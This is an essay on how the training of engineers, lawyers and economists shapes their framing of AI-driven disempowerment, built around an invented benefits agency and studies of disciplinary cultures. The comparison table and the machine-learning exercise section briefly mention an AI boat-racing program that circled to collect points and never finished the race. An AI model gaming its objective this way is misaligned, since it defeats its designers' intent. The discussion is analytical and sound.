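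The trial is weaker evidence about training than the field school, because the defence picked experts whose way of seeing would help its clients, and the jurors who adopted it had never trained as police. But the trial shows that the way evidence is sorted can determine whose conduct people examine. An auditor who sorts the benefits agency's decisions into correct and incorrect will learn a lot about the AI agents but very little about the minister who signed the contract.

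### Epistemic cultures

The broadest of these theories comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. For her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she and her colleagues spent years observing particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and molecular biologists in Heidelberg and Göttingen. An epistemic culture is the whole set of arrangements in a field that, in her words, "make up how we know what we know", including machines, routines and the division of work.

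The physicists Knorr Cetina describes in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* rarely dealt with the particles they were studying. An experiment could last up to twenty years, but the ones she followed collected data in only four periods of about four months each between 1987 and 1990. The physicists spent far more time designing, building and testing the detector, the machine that registers particles. When particles did arrive, they left faint signals among a great many uninteresting ones. One team searching for the top quark, which nobody had yet found, expected about forty genuine examples in six million candidates. A raw measurement was of little use until the physicists had combined it with theory and with computer simulations of their detector.

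The biologists worked directly with their materials every day, growing cells, breeding mice, and freezing, heating, dissolving and centrifuging samples. They trusted experience more than written instructions and would rather travel to a laboratory where a method worked than learn it from a protocol.

When something went wrong, the physicists studied the problem to find the cause, while the biologists tried several variations of the procedure and kept whichever worked, without necessarily finding out why the original had failed. Knorr Cetina compares the biologists' approach to evolution and calls it "blind variation". She does not think it inferior, and points out that molecular biology had been very successful.

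In early 1991, physicists at CERN had about 45 different sets of functions describing how quarks and gluons, the parts of a proton, are distributed inside it. They could not tell which was right, so they preferred to run their calculations with all of them and count the spread of the answers as another source of error. Knorr Cetina asks whether sociologists or philosophers would ever do this with their own rival theories, which normally lead to arguments and opposing camps. Someone with the physicists' habits might analyse the benefits agency under both the design and the power framing, and treat the gap between the two answers as a measure of ignorance.

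In a 1991 essay, also called *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina shows how biologists and physicists dealt with the same difficulty, which was that setting up a measurement well required knowing its result. Biologists sort pieces of DNA by length by pulling them through a gel with an electric current. The picture is clearest in the middle, so they should switch off the current when the pieces they care about get there, but the timing depends on the length they are trying to measure. The physicists had to choose which collisions the detector should record, and the best choice depended on the mass of the top quark, which they were trying to measure. The biologists left it to each scientist to develop a feel for the gel. The physicists compared their results with those of other detectors and with simulations, and held meetings to decide on trade-offs, such as between speed and precision.

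This fitted how they organised themselves. In the late 1990s, as many as 500 physicists worked on each of CERN's four main experiments. Knorr-Cetina's *How Superorganisms Change* likens such a collaboration, in which a member speaks for the whole group, to a colony of bees or ants. Biologists worked in smaller laboratories that people identified with the scientist in charge.

Knorr Cetina puts the difference in practices and equipment partly because the scientists' stated aims don't explain it. A physicist at CERN would say the work was meant to find and measure particles, an ordinary scientific aim that doesn't explain the years spent studying the detector's faults. Knorr Cetina's other reason is that the parts of a culture depend on one another. Suppose a biologist came to admire the physicists' methods. If the virus that carries her DNA produces the wrong protein, she has to make the virus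 again, because her chemical reactions have no equations precise enough to correct the error by calculation, as a physicist might. To work as the physicists do, she would need different tools and materials as well as different beliefs.

Changes in the arrangements can also change the scientists. In *What Is a Laboratory?*, a chapter of the book, Knorr Cetina (1999) describes how European doctors in the eighteenth century examined patients at home, in front of opinionated relatives, and were expected to let the patient talk without interrupting. Then, in new clinics in Paris, groups of doctors observed patients, most of them poor, and often conferred in Latin. Autopsies connected symptoms with damage inside the body, and the stethoscope helped doctors look for that damage in the living. Doctors came to define an illness by the damage, and the patient's own account lost much of its authority.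 In this case, a new way of knowing also moved power from patients to doctors, so the concerns of the design and power framings were hard to separate.

Knorr Cetina's comparison of physics and biology has gaps as evidence about training, though. She examined each field by contrast with the other, which brings out differences better than similarities. The two fields also study very different objects. She observed working scientists and did not follow students from the start of their education, so her study cannot separate the effects of training from self-selection. Gläser, Bielick and colleagues (2015), in *Research cultures as an explanatory factor*, argue that "culture" needs a narrower meaning before it can explain what people do. If the word covers a field's machines, habits and organisation together, it is hard to tell which of them caused a particular behaviour.

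It is also unclear how well the theory fits people who have no laboratory. Knorr Cetina (2007), in *Culture in global knowledge societies*, acknowledges that not all knowledge comes from such bounded places and extends her approach to wider networks, such as the institutions of global finance. Knorr Cetina and Reichmann (2015), in *Epistemic cultures*, describe further extensions to the humanities and policymaking. For legal scholars, the equivalent of the detector might be law reviews, case databases and courts that can turn an argument into a binding rule.

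### The same case under each theory

Suppose a machine-learning researcher and a legal scholar receive the same file on the invented benefits agency, where refusals have risen among people whose illnesses come and go. The theories lead to these predictions:

| Theory | Machine-learning researcher | Legal scholar | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law of the instrument** | Describes a wrong objective, which new tests and retraining could fix. | Describes a missing right, which a new statute could supply. | People master a new method but go on describing problems in the old way. |
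| **Trained incapacity** | Overlooks who holds the records. | Overlooks that one technical fault could run through every decision. | Senior people notice as much outside their specialty as beginners do. |
| **Exemplars** | Thinks of OpenAI's boat-racing program, which circled to collect points and never finished the race. | Thinks of *Goldberg v. Kelly*, in which the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. | People who learned from different model problems reach for the same comparison. |
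| **Professional vision** | Sorts refusals into correct and incorrect ones. | Sorts refusals by whether the claimant got reasons and a hearing. | Both mark the same facts in the file as important. |
| **Epistemic cultures** | Asks for the logs and runs the agents again on test cases. | Reads the contract and the statute, and writes an argument. | People who change workplaces keep their old way of working. |

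All five theories predict that the two will give different accounts, so finding a difference would not show which theory is right. A better test would be to see what happens when something changes, for example when the machine-learning researcher takes a good course in contract law. Kaplan's theory suggests that she would soon start to see contract problems. On Kuhn's theory, she would first have to work through many cases. Knorr Cetina's theory suggests that the course would have little effect if she then returned to a laboratory where her colleagues expect experiments and the computers are ready to run them.

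Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, fits Knorr Cetina's theory fairly well, though he may have joined OpenAI because he already thought that way. Maximilian Kasy, an economist who writes in the language of optimisation, fits Kaplan's idea less well. Optimisation seems to have influenced his vocabulary but not whom he holds responsible.

All of these theories deal mainly with what people notice, how they work and which solutions occur to them, and do little to explain blame directly. This is a difficulty because, in print, the disciplines differ most clearly on whom they blame, while their remedies overlap. If familiar tools were the main influence, we would expect the remedies to differ at least as much. Political belief and financial interest are more obvious explanations for whom people blame.

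### Objections

The law of the instrument is an aphorism that is easy to apply after the fact. A believer can say that an engineer who proposes better tests is using her familiar tools, and can say the same if she proposes a tax, as Jan Kulveit and his colleagues do, because a tax is a kind of mechanism. Kaplan described the law as a common shortcoming but had not measured how common it was. Testing it would require writing down in advance which tools each person has and which descriptions of the problem would count as favouring those tools. Experiments on problem framing try to do something like this. Goodwin's theory should be tested the same way, since almost any description involves some coding and highlighting.

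Using the tool one knows best can also be sensible. In *Thinking through the implications*, the programmer MacIver (2017) dislikes the scorn in the saying, because hitting a lot of things is a good way to find out what hammers can do. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who built computer models of the mind, made a similar argument in 1963. According to *Mark Twain?*, a history of the saying, he admitted that the computer program "may be our current hammer" but thought that people had to try it to judge its value.

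In the benefits agency, few people other than the machine-learning researcher can work out why the agents refuse so many claimants with fluctuating illnesses, so her month would be wasted on procurement law. Division of labour becomes a problem when a specialist mistakes her part for the whole, or when an agency consults only one kind of specialist. Someone who says "I will check the agents, and a lawyer should look at the contract" has chosen a task without framing the whole problem as technical. Kulveit and his colleagues ask other disciplines for help, which puts them closer to this person than to an engineer who treats every problem as technical.

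The theories also apply to the people who use them against engineers. Kaplan wrote his book for behavioural scientists, and the organisational theorist Weick quoted the law of the instrument in a chapter on laboratory experiments in organisations. Veblen was attacking people in business. Goodwin marked up his video stills to direct readers to what he found relevant, and he acknowledges that his own analysis relies on the practices he studies.

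Science and technology studies also has its own methods. *These Were Not Boring Meetings* (García-Sancho and Knorr Cetina, 2018) describes a 1976 conference at Cornell University as a founding moment for the field, when an anthropological approach to studying science took hold. Researchers who learn to watch how experts negotiate and classify things will tend to find negotiation and classification. Given the benefits agency's file, they might explain well how staff and software came to agree on what a "closed case" is, but never check whether a different reward would have reduced the refusals.

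Either side could still be right. An archaeologist needs training to see a post hole, but the post may well have been there. Similarly, a legal scholar may notice the vendor's contract only because of a legal education, but the contract may still be the reason the agency cannot take its service back. Someone has to examine the contract to find out.

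## What are engineers, lawyers and economists taught to treat as a problem?

Students learn what counts as a problem in their field largely from the exercises their teachers set and mark, which Kuhn called exemplars. An engineering student calculates the load on a beam, a law student works out who should win a lawsuit, and an economics student finds the tax that would make a factory pollute less. If training produces the two framings, engineering exercises should reward students for meeting or improving a specification, and exercises in law and economics should reward them for noticing who owns and controls things. Engineering exercises mostly fit this expectation, but the standard first courses in law and economics mostly don't, at least in the United States, where nearly all the research comes from.

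### The engineering exercise

Gary Downey, an anthropologist of engineering, and Juan Lucena spent two years among engineering students at an American public university. They followed 13 courses and met 12 focus groups every two weeks for a year. *When Students Resist* (Downey and Lucena, 2002) describes a five-step method for solving problems, which the students knew as Given, Find, Equations, Diagram and Solution. A student takes the numbers out of a short description, decides which quantity to find, picks the equations, draws an idealised picture of the forces at work, and calculates the answer. Students do this thousands of times before they graduate. They also learn to set aside their feelings about a problem, on the view that feelings can only get in the way.

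Downey and Lucena then joined a final-year design course whose instructor wanted students to define a problem for themselves. One team of four mechanical engineering students had to make something for disabled people and had no idea how to begin. One member searched a library database for "blind" and "engineering". After visiting a school for deaf and blind children, the team decided to build a machine that would copy pictures as raised dots. They rejected an optical scanner, which seemed the natural choice, because scanners belonged to electrical engineering. They also rejected their instructor's suggestion of a plastic film that swells when heated, because they had not studied plastics. They settled on a rather clumsy mechanical tracer attached to a Braille punch because they had taken courses on linkages.

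This is close to what the law of the instrument predicts, but it describes only one team, which met for about 15 minutes a week on a course worth few credits. The four students came to engineering for different reasons. One had worked as a mechanical inspector for fifteen years and loved design, and another had excelled at mathematics and science. They still ended up with much the same view of what real engineering was, which is some evidence that the curriculum influenced them.

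Machine learning has its own version of the exercise. Beginners often use MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The student chooses a loss function, which scores how wrong each guess is, and has a computer search for the settings that make the average loss as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the correct digit, f(xᵢ) is the program's guess, ℓ is the loss function, and n is the number of training images, usually 60,000. The student then tries the program on the other 10,000 images, and the share it gets right is its score. Researchers compare models in a similar way on benchmarks, which are shared tests with known answers.

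People rarely disagree about whether a digit is a 7. But a student could run the same exercise on the invented benefits agency's old files, with yᵢ meaning "eligible" or "not eligible", and every step would still work. The formula has no term for who made those earlier decisions, whether the agency should automate such decisions, or who will own the program.

Alignment researchers depart from this exercise by distrusting the objective. They expect a capable system to find ways of scoring well that nobody wanted. However, they usually respond by looking for a better objective or a better test, which is another exercise of the same form. The training fits the design framing well, but people who enjoy such exercises are also more likely to choose the degree.

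### Do engineering students lose interest in the public?

Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, found that engineering students' concern for the public fell significantly over the course of their education. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014), she used surveys of 326 students at four American colleges, from their first year until 18 months after graduation. More than half were at MIT, and the others were at the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. The surveys covered how much professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines matter to a successful career. They also covered how much students personally valued goals such as improving society and helping people in need.

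*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier analysis of 245 students from the same project, reports the size of the changes. Between the first and third years, the average importance of the three career items fell from 4.35 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. The rating for understanding how people use machines fell most, from 4.28 to 3.55, while the rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. By the fourth year, the average for personal values had fallen from 2.90 to 2.72. Of those values, the rating for promoting racial understanding fell most and the rating for improving society fell least.

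The high scores in the first year are evidence against the simplest selection explanation, that people who don't care about the public choose engineering. Cech also followed the same students over time and excluded those who left engineering, so the decline can't be explained by the most concerned students leaving. But the career questions may measure what students expect their jobs to reward, not what they care about. A student back from an internship might have noticed that understanding how people use machines doesn't lead to promotion, and still care about it as much as before. The smaller drop in personal values fits that reading, although the two sets of questions are not strictly comparable.

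Cech blames the programmes. Students rated their programme's emphasis on ethical and social issues well below its emphasis on mathematics and science, and those who saw less emphasis on public welfare tended to lose more of their concern. She calls this a causal relationship, which is stronger than her evidence allows. Students' ratings of emphasis, together with gender and college, accounted for only about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in how much the two overall scores changed. She had no comparison group outside engineering, so students in other subjects might have lost concern too. *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, a summary of the 2014 article, reports that beliefs varied little between the four colleges, even though two had set out to teach engineering differently, and that concern did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs.

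Cech attributes the decline to a professional culture made up of three beliefs: that social and political matters are irrelevant to real engineering, that technical skills are more valuable than social ones, and that success reflects talent and effort. The belief about success is the most relevant to the power framing. Cech writes that it "frames existing social structures as fair and just" (quoted in Glessmer, 2025, *Currently reading Cech (2014)*), and someone who sees them that way has little reason to ask how a company's owners came to control it. However, her survey questions measured concern about the public rather than these beliefs, and people can be very concerned about the public and still think the solution is a better objective, as many alignment researchers do.

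### Can engineers learn to define problems?

Cynthia Atman, who studies engineering education at the University of Washington, has spent years examining how engineers scope a problem, meaning how they decide what it includes before they solve it. Morozov, Kilgore and Atman (2007), in *Breadth in Design Problem Scoping*, asked 124 first-year students and four experienced engineers what they would consider in designing a retaining wall system for the Mississippi, which had flooded badly. The researchers sorted each factor by its subject:

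| Subject of the factor | First-year students | Experienced engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 24% | 30% |
| Logistical, including cost | 27% | 28% |
| Natural, such as weather and wildlife | 30% | 18% |
| Social, such as towns and safety | 18% | 24% |

The experienced engineers named a larger share of social factors than the beginning students did, which trained incapacity would not predict. But the engineers talked for up to half an hour while the students wrote for ten minutes, and one engineer supplied more than half of the statements. The researchers had also chosen these four engineers from a group of 19 partly because they had asked for many kinds of information in an earlier task, so they were already broad thinkers.

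Their comments are more informative than the percentages. One doubted that the job needed expensive retaining walls. Another, whom Morozov and colleagues call Eric, thought occasional flooding might be acceptable on farmland but not at a hospital. He added that a town with little money might use sandbags, while the federal government might pay for concrete. A political economist would probably have asked why the town had so little money and who decided where the federal money went. Engineers can think broadly about people without thinking about power, as Eric did when he treated the budget as one of the conditions of the job. The researchers' own scheme also classes funding as logistical.

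*Exploring problem scoping approaches* (2025) examined the journals of 14 third-year materials engineering students and found that the students gathered information about the client, the context and themselves as designers before setting goals.

In *The Engineering Cultures Syllabus as Formation Narrative* (Downey, 2008), Downey argues that the five-step method makes no provision for working with people who define the problem differently. Under this method, once a student has drawn a boundary around a problem, anyone who draws it elsewhere is simply wrong. He thinks engineers should work with such people to define problems as well as solve them. In his elective course at Virginia Tech, students identify each perspective on a problem and ask where its holders stand, what they know and what they want. They also ask whose definition they are using, because when one definition prevails, "someone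 gains a little power and someone loses a little power". Given the benefits agency's file, such a student might notice that "closed cases" is the vendor's definition of success, which no claimant chose.

Downey argued that engineers should help define problems, partly because he thought they were losing their authority over technology. *The Veiled Problem of "Problem Solution"* (Kleine, Nieusma and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as saying that whoever successfully defines a problem "also takes possession of it". Engineers who become better at defining problems could therefore gain more power over everyone else, so it matters that Downey wants them to share the task.

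Kleine and colleagues built a degree at the Colorado School of Mines around his approach and found it insufficient. If students must still submit a number, an optimised model or a design, they will define the problem so that it has that kind of answer, which makes it hard to propose something like a claimants' union. ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, requires graduates to be able to "identify, formulate, and solve complex engineering problems" by applying engineering, science and mathematics.

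Some newer courses for computing students deal with companies and their interests. Cech and her colleague Cynthia Finelli tried one at the University of Michigan in autumn 2024 with 16 students, most of them taking master's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science. The course, described in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025), met for two hours a week over seven weeks. Students compared a professional code of ethics with the ethics statements of companies such as Google and Palantir. They read about Google's retreat from supporting ethics research and why start-ups neglect public welfare in their early decisions. They then wrote opinion articles and planned how they would blow the whistle in several cases, considering the legal protections and the risks.

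This syllabus covers commercial pressure more directly than most of what engineers study, but its remedy is for an engineer to speak up, which would leave the company's ownership unchanged. The course was also a one-credit elective. Cech herself had earlier told IEEE Spectrum, for *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, that one-credit ethics courses "may be part of the problem", because they are separate from what students regard as the real content.

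American students are not typical of engineers everywhere. Downey notes that French engineers have traditionally prized mathematical theory and hoped to work in government, where they were the highest-ranked profession, while British engineers have valued practical skill and worked mostly in private industry. An engineer who expects to run a ministry may well think differently about who should control a technology than one who expects to work for a company.

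### What law students learn to leave out

Law schools in the United States still rely heavily on the case method, which Christopher Columbus Langdell introduced at Harvard in 1870. Students read appeal court decisions, and the teacher questions them in class, often without warning. They must say who the parties are, what right the plaintiff claims, whether the court has jurisdiction (the authority to decide), which rule applies and what remedy follows. Wilensky (2023), who teaches at Michigan's law school, writes that the method has become somewhat less dominant but is still the main one in many classrooms, especially in the first year.

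Many American law students read *Hawkins v. McGee*, a 1929 case, in their first weeks. A surgeon promised a young man a perfect hand, grafted skin from his chest onto his palm, and left him with a hairy, barely usable hand. The court held that the surgeon owed the difference in value between the hand he had promised and the one he delivered. The method rewards students for working out what the surgeon owed rather than for saying he should be ashamed.

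Elizabeth Mertz, an anthropologist and law professor, studied how teachers bring about this change. For her book *The Language of Law School* (2007), she analysed recordings of first-year contracts classes at eight law schools. She chose the schools to represent the whole range of prestige, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Learning to 'Think Like a Lawyer'* (2007). Professors steered students away from discussing conflicts in moral and emotional terms, according to the foundation's summary of the book. The legal language was the same whether or not a professor taught by Socratic questioning, according to the ABA Journal's *Profs Need Humility, Students Flexibility*, so one teaching style cannot explain the change. Mertz thinks this language has benefits but can close students' minds to other ways of seeing the world.

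Lawyers can frame a problem differently from people in other disciplines, including the social sciences. Mertz (2007) notes in *Inside the Law School Classroom* that lawyers questioning an expert witness often use a framework that conflicts with basic assumptions of the expert's discipline. The people in a dispute may also understand it differently from the lawyers who translate their stories. This is a reason to be careful about grouping lawyers with social scientists in contrast to engineers.

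Mertz's findings count against the idea that legal training as such produces the power framing. First-year contracts would be a good place to teach bargaining strength, but the classes she recorded mostly taught students to set social context aside, much as the engineering students learned to keep their feelings out of a calculation. However, Mertz studied classroom talk and did not test what students believed before and after. Contract law also treats the parties as formal equals more than most legal subjects do. Labour law and antitrust are largely about unequal power, and even contracts courses usually include *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), in which a court held that a judge could refuse to enforce an unfair contract with a customer who had no meaningful choice.

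The case method may do more to explain blame. Every lawsuit has a defendant, someone accused of a wrong who may have to put it right, whereas an engineering exercise has a quantity that is too high or too low. Three years of studying lawsuits could make a lawyer quicker to blame the vendor's owners or the minister, and published accounts of disempowerment differ most between disciplines on blame. But this habit suits gradual disempowerment rather badly. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must show a particular injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, and judges generally turn away complaints about harms that everybody shares. A lawyer who thought only in this way might conclude that a slow loss of influence across a whole society is not a legal problem.

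Some teachers use the same kind of case to make the opposite point. *Reloading the Canon*, an essay on critical legal teaching, describes a first contracts class built around a Louisiana case from 1962. Appeal courts usually accept a trial judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law afresh. The essay suggests that racial prejudice might have led the appeal court's majority to resolve an ambiguous point in a way that let them overturn the trial court. Students learn to ask what the rules leave out and whom the omission helps. They study the same subject as the students Mertz recorded, so the difference comes from the teacher's approach to law.

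### Efficiency and power in economics

Economics students learn to look for gains that people have failed to make. Economists usually call an outcome efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, and a problem is typically something that keeps a market from reaching such an outcome. Suppose each tonne of waste a factory puts into a river costs the fishers downstream $30, and the factory could avoid the next tonne for $20. Avoiding it would leave the two sides $10 better off in total. A tax of $30 a tonne gives the factory a reason to cut its waste until avoiding another tonne would cost more than $30. Students can check the answer, and the exercise is similar in form to an engineering one.

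Most economics students learn an argument about ownership from Ronald Coase's 1960 paper on social cost. If bargaining cost nothing, a factory that dumps waste into a river and the people who fish there would agree on the efficient amount of waste whichever of them owned the river. Ownership would determine only who paid whom. Coase stressed that bargaining is usually costly, but students often remember the simpler version. Who should own the river then becomes a question of distribution, which textbooks tend to treat separately or leave to politics. The economist Abba Lerner wrote in 1972 that "an economic transaction is a solved political problem", and he thought economics had gained its standing by choosing solved political problems to study.

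Political economists doubt that the political problem has been solved. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued around 1990 that an employment contract cannot specify how hard someone will work. Employers therefore pay somewhat more than workers could expect if they lost their jobs, so the threat of dismissal gives employers power even in a competitive market. Bowles later co-wrote *The Economy*, a free introductory textbook from the CORE project that teaches these ideas. In one chapter, a farmer called Angela works land and Bruno takes a share of the grain. At first he can use force, then he owns the land and she can refuse his terms, and later she and other workers win a law that limits their hours. Students work out the division of grain under each set of rules, with the same curves and constraints as in any other introductory course.

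An economist can study power without giving up optimisation, as Kasy does when he writes about AI. Daron Acemoglu's work on institutions also uses conventional models to explain why people with political power may block changes that would make a country richer. Teachers differ in the questions they teach students to answer with these tools.

### Schools within a discipline

The same holds for law, where two schools of thought have drawn opposite lessons from economics. Law and economics spread through American law schools from the 1970s, and judges could take a short course in it. Its adherents evaluate legal rules largely by their effects on incentives and efficiency. Applying the design framing to the benefits agency's contract, they would probably say that paying the vendor for each closed case rewards the wrong thing, and would redraft the payment clause.

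The law and political economy movement arose in opposition to this. It took its present form in 2017 around a blog and a project at Yale Law School. In 2020, making the movement's case in the *Yale Law Journal*, Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Singh Grewal, Amy Kapczynski and K. Sabeel Rahman wrote that scholars had come to judge the law of markets, such as contract and property, by efficiency, while constitutional law largely ignored economic inequality. As a result, they said, neither part of the curriculum dealt properly with economic power. They wanted lawyers to study how law creates that power and how democratic politics could change it.

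The idea is older than the movement. Robert Hale, who taught at Columbia, argued in 1923 that the state is already involved in every wage bargain, because property law lets a factory owner keep everyone else out, and people without property therefore have to work on some owner's terms.

The movement trains people through optional courses, shared syllabuses and student groups, and most of its American members first took the kind of first-year classes that Mertz recorded. The power framing therefore seems to come from particular schools of thought within law and within economics more than from either discipline as a whole. That makes self-selection harder to rule out, because students who already worry about concentrated wealth are the most likely to join. Attending the same law school doesn't determine which problem a lawyer focuses on, since Julie Cohen, who writes about oligarchy, and Jesse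 Fried, who worries about OpenAI's investors, both have law degrees from Harvard.

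## Does training change how people frame problems?

Julie Cohen and Jesse Fried may disagree because they took different courses at Harvard, because they already thought differently when they arrived, or because of what they have done since. To find out what training does, researchers can give people from different fields the same problem, or observe the same people before and after they study something. Nobody seems to have done either with AI disempowerment, but psychologists, management researchers and economists have done both with other subjects, including Soviet farming and prison sentences. Their results suggest training can change how people treat a problem, sometimes within weeks, but simple comparisons between professions are a poor guide to the size of its effect.

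### The Soviet farm problem

In a 1983 study, the psychologist James Voss and his colleagues asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture. Crop productivity had been low for several years, and they had to explain how they would raise production. Some participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, and others were political scientists who worked on other areas, such as Latin America. The rest were chemists and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Schunn and Anderson, in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, summarise how the groups differed:

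| | Soviet specialists | Other political scientists | Chemists | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time spent representing the problem** | A great deal | A great deal | Little | Little |
| **Solutions** | Few and abstract | Few and abstract | Many and more concrete | Many and more concrete |
| **Supporting arguments** | Long | Short | Short | Short |

Representing a problem means working out what it consists of before trying to solve it, for instance by asking why earlier ministers failed. Two invented examples of solutions are "use more fertiliser", which is concrete, and "give farm managers better incentives", which is more abstract.

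The chemists probably went straight to fixes because they knew little about Soviet farming, rather than because their technical training led them to ignore politics. Undergraduates studying Soviet politics answered in the same way, and they probably knew little about Soviet farming either. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. Someone who doesn't know how the ministry sets prices can hardly include prices in an account of what is wrong. Voss and his colleagues could have checked this by also giving everyone a chemistry problem, such as a factory process that yields too little. If the political scientists had responded with a long list of concrete fixes, ignorance would have been the better explanation for both results.

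The three comparisons also concern the form of an answer more than its content. They could show little difference between a chemist who listed ten kinds of fertiliser and one who listed ten changes to farm ownership, though only the first would have framed the problem as technical.

The political scientists who worked on other regions are more informative. Their arguments were short, presumably because they knew less than the Soviet specialists, but they still began by working out what the problem was, a habit that carried over from one part of political science to another. They may have learned it in training, or people who enjoy complicated causes may be more likely to become political scientists.

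Schraagen found something similar in 1993, when he asked psychologists and psychology students to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other specialities planned their studies as systematically as experts in sensory psychology did. The non-specialists' designs were logical, but many would probably have failed for practical reasons that the experts knew about. An alignment researcher who designs a new voting system could likewise miss practical problems that an expert in voting systems would know about.

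The wording of the farm question may have mattered too. Schunn and Anderson consider it closer to engineering than to science because it asked for a practical result. They cite earlier research in which people with an engineering goal were less likely than people with a scientific goal to investigate what each variable did. If a minister asks one person to reduce wrongful refusals at the benefits agency and another to explain them, the first may do less to find the causes, regardless of what either person studied.

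### Executives who saw their own department's problem

Dearborn and Simon published the best-known experiment on this subject in 1958. They asked 23 executives to read a long case about a steel company and name the problem a new president should deal with first. According to *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter in a popular book on decision-making, six of the executives worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight elsewhere. Eighty-three percent of the sales executives named sales as the most important problem, compared with 29 percent of the others.

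Those percentages amount to five of the six sales executives and five of the other 17. Generations of management students have learned this result, but it depends heavily on one person's answer. If department made no difference, and ten of the 23 executives were going to name sales anyway, the chance that those ten would include at least five of the six sales executives is about 3.5 percent. If one of the five sales executives who named sales had answered differently, the chance would have been about 13 percent.

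The experiment also concerns where people worked, which may have little to do with what they studied. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien discuss it as an effect of the division of labour, in which an organisation directs people's attention by assigning them particular tasks. This is closer to Knorr Cetina's view that surroundings shape what people notice than to the idea that their degrees do.

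When Walsh returned to the question in 1988, he also examined managers' belief structures (their general ideas about what makes a company succeed) and did not find that managers simply see their own department's problem. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues then repeated both studies systematically in *The selective perception of managers revisited* (1997). They concluded that the earlier results differed because the studies had used different procedures. Managers noticed a broader range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more.

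Dearborn and Simon had asked what the new president should do first, so people could name only their top problem. A sales executive might also have noticed the factory's troubles but ranked them second. Similarly, an engineer who has room for one cause of disempowerment may write about bad objectives, but add the vendor's ownership if asked for five. A journal article with a single thesis imposes a similar limit, so the published literature may make engineers and lawyers seem less aware of each other's concerns than they are.

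Beyer and colleagues still found relationships between experience and perception, but most were negative. Experience in an area was associated more with failing to notice certain problems than with noticing them. They called this "selective imperception", which resembles trained incapacity. They also found that managers' belief structures did not explain the link between experience and perception, although Walsh and others had expected them to. People's beliefs about how a company works therefore seem to be a poor guide to what they will notice in a case.

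Studies of real companies give experience an even smaller role. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that the departments in which top executives had worked did not affect which changes they perceived outside their organisations. Experience could still influence what executives notice inside their organisations.

*How Influential is Experience?* (Stimpert and Duhaime, 2008) surveyed the leaders of large, diversified companies and found no association between their careers and their beliefs about how to manage such a company. Earlier research on such companies was inconsistent. One study found that chief executives with backgrounds in finance, accounting or law were more likely to expand by buying other companies, but another study with a comparable sample did not. One possible reason, which Stimpert and Duhaime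 mention, is that two people can have similar careers and draw different lessons from them. Counting someone's years in each department or recording their degree would miss this.

### Separating training from selection

A sales executive may notice sales problems because of the job, or may have gone into sales because of an interest in customers. Researchers can separate these explanations if they measure people at the start as well as at the end. Suppose 60 percent of new engineering students and 40 percent of new law students choose the design framing when they read about the benefits agency, and by graduation the figures are 75 percent and 35 percent. Then:

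final gap = gap at the start + difference in how much the groups changed

40 points = 20 points + 20 points

The gap between the two groups at the start of their training is a selection effect. Any later change in the gap is a training effect if the researchers followed the same students and nothing else affected the two groups differently. Internships could affect them differently, and so could a scandal at a technology company that law students followed more closely. Cech's surveys covered only engineering students, so they measure how those students changed but not whether another group changed by a different amount.

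A lottery would be better because it makes the groups alike at the start, on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. Universities do not assign students to degrees by lottery, but they sometimes assign teachers more or less at random, and a waiting list for a popular course can come fairly close to randomizing when people attend.

### Federal judges who took an economics course

The short course that taught judges law and economics had a waiting list. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) use that list to estimate how economics training affected American federal judges. Their study is the best evidence so far that training can change how professionals make decisions.

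Henry Manne, a leading figure in law and economics, founded the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. Judges attended for two or three weeks, usually at a beach hotel, with expenses paid and families invited. Large companies and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The judges studied subjects such as supply and demand, property rights, regulation and the Coase theorem (the argument about bargaining over pollution), and some statistics. Classes could run from nine in the morning until after ten at night, and the lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

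Comparing these judges with those who stayed at home would be misleading, since judges who like markets might be keener to go. Ash and colleagues mainly compare judges who all attended at some point but went in different years. In simplified form, their model is:

outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × attended + other differences

Here "attended" is 0 before the judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, and γ is the effect they want to estimate. Controlling for the judge's usual level removes the influence of lasting traits, such as a fixed political outlook. Controlling for the court's level that year removes the influence of anything that affected all its judges, such as a new Supreme Court ruling. The estimate therefore compares a judge's change after the course with the change among colleagues whose own attendance status had not just changed. Courts mostly assign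 cases at random, so a change in these judges' cases is unlikely to explain the results.

The comparison works only if the year of attendance has little to do with changes in a judge's views. Manne's institute invited every federal judge and admitted them in order of application. From 1977 until the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were slightly more likely to attend at some point, but party did not predict the year. Older judges tended to go earlier. A judge could still have become interested in economics, applied at once and got a place, but the queue makes that a less likely explanation for a change in views.

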